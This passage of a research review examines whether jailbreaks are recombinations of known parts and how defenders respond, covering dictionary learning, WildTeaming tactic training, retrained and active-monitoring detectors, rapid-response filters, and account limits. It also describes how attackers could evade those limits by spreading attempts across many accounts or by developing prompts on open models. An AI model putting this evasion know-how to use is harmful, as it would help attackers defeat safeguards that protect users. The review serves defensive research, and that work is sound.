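| A partner of unrelated or untested text, of the same length | Success from longer prompts or larger changes | No |
| The full search without crossover | Other operators finding equally good prompts | No |
| New requests for the winning prompts | Luck in choosing the best of many | No |
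| Harmless questions with known answers | Replies that agree but are wrong | No |

Yu and colleagues did test templates from the full program on new questions and models, but that can't show which operator deserved the credit.

These tests would also have to be large. A researcher would need about 240 requests in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a stack that succeeds 30% of the time from a 19% baseline, at the usual 5% significance level. If the stack succeeded 24% of the time, each group would need more than 1,000 requests. Testing the stack and the baseline on the same requests would usually reduce these numbers. GPTFuzzer's comparison used 100 questions and AutoDAN's used 520 requests, so tests of that size could easily miss a modest benefit from stacking.

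## Are new attacks made of known parts, and does that help defenders?

Recombination could help defenders even if stacking adds little to an attack's success. If most new jailbreaks reuse parts of old ones, a developer who trains a model to resist many combinations of those parts may have prepared it for attacks that nobody has written yet. Dabas and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, arguing that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of elements from earlier ones.

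Timm and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they collected their 67 building blocks. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they mostly wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms as public ones.

### How a dictionary of attacks works

Dabas and colleagues break published attacks into reusable elements using dictionary learning. This method looks for a short list of elements (the dictionary) from which a program can rebuild every item in a collection, using only a few elements for each item. Each attack first has to become a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning. The program then looks for elements D and weights a that keep this total small:

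‖x − Da‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the attack. The second part penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three numbers record how much a harmless template uses role-play, verse and changed spelling, and the dictionary contains only role-play (1, 0, 0) and verse (0, 1, 0). If we ignore the penalty, weights of 3 and 4 rebuild a template at (3, 4, 0) exactly. A template at (3, 4, 5) can't be rebuilt exactly because neither dictionary entry includes changed spelling. The dictionary accounts for (9 + 16) / 50, or half, of that template's squared length.

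Dabas and colleagues report that elements of earlier attacks account well for later ones, and that the fit improves as they draw elements from more techniques. They also report that training models on new combinations of these elements improved resistance to unseen attacks while keeping refusals of harmless requests low.

The training result matters more than a good fit, because a dictionary can fit new attacks well even if they aren't made of known parts. If the dictionary in the example gains a third element, (0, 0, 1), it can rebuild any three numbers exactly, so a perfect fit would reveal nothing about the attacks. Some improvement in fit is also likely whenever a dictionary grows. H4RM3L, the notation for chaining text transformations, is an extreme case. According to Doumbouya and colleagues, its general-purpose transformations can express any attack that doesn't need access to the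 model's internals, so the fact that H4RM3L can express a new attack doesn't show that the attack recombines old ones.

A more demanding test would freeze the dictionary at some date, then compare how well it fits later jailbreaks and ordinary writing, such as complaint letters and short stories. If it fits both equally well, its elements are too broad for us to learn much about jailbreaks from them.

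### Tactics from real conversations

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics from what users had typed to chatbots. They took the conversations that a moderation filter had flagged in two large public logs and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then processed the rest, separating the plain request in each prompt from the tactics around it and adding new tactics where it found them. It recorded 105,438 tactics, which the researchers reduced to 5,688 by grouping those with similar definitions.

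That is an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt, while people who classified jailbreaks by hand had applied about two labels to each one. The same procedure found 1.8 to 2.1 tactics per prompt in three collections of safety-training data that Jiang and colleagues considered not adversarial enough. The number of labels does differ between the two kinds of prompts, although longer prompts probably get more labels. But if GPT-4 finds about two tactics even in the safety-training prompts, it will probably find a known part in almost any new attack.

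To turn the tactics into training data, the researchers had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. They did the same with harmless requests, so that a model couldn't learn to refuse a prompt just because it looked like a jailbreak. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples, both alone and with 200,000 safety examples added. The safety examples were divided equally among four kinds: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without tactics. The table also includes versions trained with only some of the four kinds.

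| Safety data added | ASR, new prompts made the same way | ASR, human-written templates | Harmless requests with tactics that the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Requests with tactics only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The fall from 71.0% to 1.7% is the less informative result, because the same process produced the training and test prompts. On human-written DAN-style templates, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 14.0%. The second result is probably a better guide to attacks from other sources, though people wrote many of those templates in the same period as the conversations that supplied the tactics.

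The model trained without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless requests that used jailbreak tactics. It also resisted the human-written templates less well than the model trained on all four kinds of data. The harmless examples may have helped the second model learn what makes a prompt harmful, but its larger training set may also have helped.

The training had little effect on the model's usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

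These comparisons don't show that training on combinations was necessary. They vary the kind of request but not the number of tactics in each prompt, and examples with one tactic each might have worked just as well.

### Whether the model has to see the parts

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) comes closer to testing new parts. Its researchers trained a model on combinations of operations from two or three of five jailbreak methods, then tested it on four methods built from other operations. All four had an attack success rate below 10%. But the protection was strongest when the training operations were related to those in the new attacks, so some of the "unseen" attacks may have been fairly familiar. The researchers also attribute part of the result to a training algorithm that encourages the model to explore new operations.

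*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that defenders need a list of parts. Its defence adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the components a language model uses to relate one word to another. The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and the gibberish prompts of GCG, and 96.44% after training on plain harmful requests alone. Over-refusal barely changed, at 10.08% and 10.32% respectively.

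In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, however, a model trained on plain requests alone remained vulnerable to most of the new prompts that contained tactics. The two studies may not conflict, because they used different models, tests and training methods. Their results suggest that whether a model needs examples of the parts depends on how developers train it. A study of combined attacks should therefore include a version of the model trained only on plain requests. Otherwise, it may attribute protection to the combinations that plain requests would have provided anyway.

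### Detectors that retrain as prompts change

Piet and colleagues updated a separate detector instead of the chat model. Their data contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on human labels for the first month. After that, the detector labelled each week's prompts, and they retrained it on those labels.

A detector that was never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Weekly retraining reduced this to 0.3%, the same as when people supplied every label. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly enough that each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's.

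The test was fairly easy. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks, 3,000 came from a simulation based on Jailbreak Chat's votes and used only 76 templates, so the detector encountered many templates repeatedly. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector. Retraining also depended on having enough human labels at the start. When those labels covered only one week and the detector was allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 98.0% without it, probably because retraining had begun to reinforce its own labeling mistakes.

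Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can produce many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million messages and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. The detector catches 997 jailbreaks but also flags 999 harmless messages, so about half of its flags are wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches 998 jailbreaks but flags 9,990 harmless messages, so about ten out of eleven flags are wrong.

Piet and colleagues then tried prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, which the training data didn't include. Of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's. GCG's low rate isn't surprising, because its gibberish has little in common with human writing. But AutoDAN starts from a DAN-type prompt and rewords it, so a person would probably recognise the parts, and the detector still mostly missed them. Even a complete list of known parts won't help a detector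 that can't recognise them in new wording. However, Piet and colleagues call AutoDAN's additions "suffixes", so the prompts they tested may have been less like ordinary role-play prompts than the original program's were.

Their second detector, active monitoring, works without recognising the wording. When a response appears harmful, it replaces the request in the prompt with ten others, each asking for a different kind of harm. If the new responses contain at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of AutoDAN's successful prompts and 79% of GCG's. On the 2023 data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Because it starts from a harmful response, it finds new attacks only after they have worked.

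In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, found a similar weakness in detectors that read a model's internal activity. The study used 18 sets of prompts and measured how often a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt. It did so 99.6% of the time when the training and test prompts came from the same sets, and 91.2% of the time when the test prompts came from a set not used in training.

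Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a neural-network form of dictionary learning, to divide the model's internal activity into 131,072 features. He looked at the 50 that influenced one detector most and measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single set of prompts:

retention = lowest weight after leaving out one set / original weight.

For 14 of the 50, retention was 0.5 or lower. These features may detect where a prompt came from, for example from the layout of an email, rather than anything that makes an attack work. Removing all 14 hardly changed the detector's performance, so they don't explain its errors on new sets. But they show that a dictionary element can help identify the attacks in a collection without being part of what makes them work.

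### Variants of one observed attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed waiting for new attacks and reacting quickly. To test this, they took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They then trained an input filter on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.

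This reduced the ASR by an average of 99.6% across three target models on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies, such as one with a different cipher. An attack that had succeeded half the time would succeed 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the generated variants mattered. They trained one filter on the six observed examples repeated many times, and another on the same quantity of varied prompts. The attack success rate, averaged over both kinds of test, was 12% with the first filter and about 1.3% with the second, so the variety must have made most of the difference. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones.

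Wrongful refusals rose only slightly, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted the filter to keep them near the original level. They measured this on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts that also supplied the harmless training examples, so the rate could be higher for other users.

The altered versions were still variants of strategies that the filter had seen, so the 93.6% doesn't measure how well it would handle a new kind of part. Peng and colleagues also left open whether attackers who knew about the method could exploit it. The developer also has to notice the first successful attack, and by then it may be too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

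### What a list of parts leaves out

A new kind of part can quickly make a list incomplete. The five-part prompt in the earlier example had 3,125 combinations. If somebody invents a sixth part, also with four options, the total rises to 5⁶ = 15,625. Of these, 12,500 (80%) contain the new part, so none of them would be in the training data of a model trained on all the original combinations.

A model could still refuse many of the new combinations, because it might recognise the older parts or the harmful request itself. To find out how many, a researcher could leave a whole family of techniques out of training, such as all encodings, and then test the model on attacks that depend on that family. Timm and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out methods that repeatedly adjust a prompt based on the target's responses.

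### Making the search more expensive

Developers can also make jailbreaks harder to find, whatever their parts are, by limiting queries, closing the accounts of people who keep trying, and revealing less in refusals. GPTFuzzer averaged 345 queries per question on Llama 2, which cost only a few cents. If a company closed an account after 20 failed attempts and each new account cost $5, the same search would need about 18 accounts and cost around $90.

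This works only if the attacker runs the search on the protected service. The attacker can instead develop a prompt on an open model and send it to the real target once, though such transfer is unreliable, as AutoDAN's results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed.

Limits on each account are also less effective against a community. If 1,000 people make three attempts each, they test 3,000 prompts without any one account looking unusual, and everyone can copy a prompt that works. To detect this, the company would have to look for similar prompts across accounts.

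Closing accounts makes false alarms more serious. A company could wait for three flags in 100 messages before closing an account. If each harmless message independently had a 0.1% chance of a flag, this rule would affect only about one innocent user in 6,600. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a crime novelist or a security researcher may repeatedly set off the detector with the same kind of harmless work.

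Less informative refusals make it harder for a search to tell which failed attempts came close to working. Novices who wrote jailbreaks from scratch had the same problem when the refusals they received were identical. Less informative refusals hinder GPTFuzzer less, because it can test a template on 100 questions and count the successes. They also make it harder for ordinary users to find out why the service refused a harmless request.

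At least one company, X, has changed its terms of service so that it can close jailbreakers' accounts. Timm and colleagues estimated that in July 2026 the cost of finding a widely applicable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. They left out methods that search against a live target because running them on every combination and request would have cost too much. An attacker who needs one working prompt would pay for only one such search.
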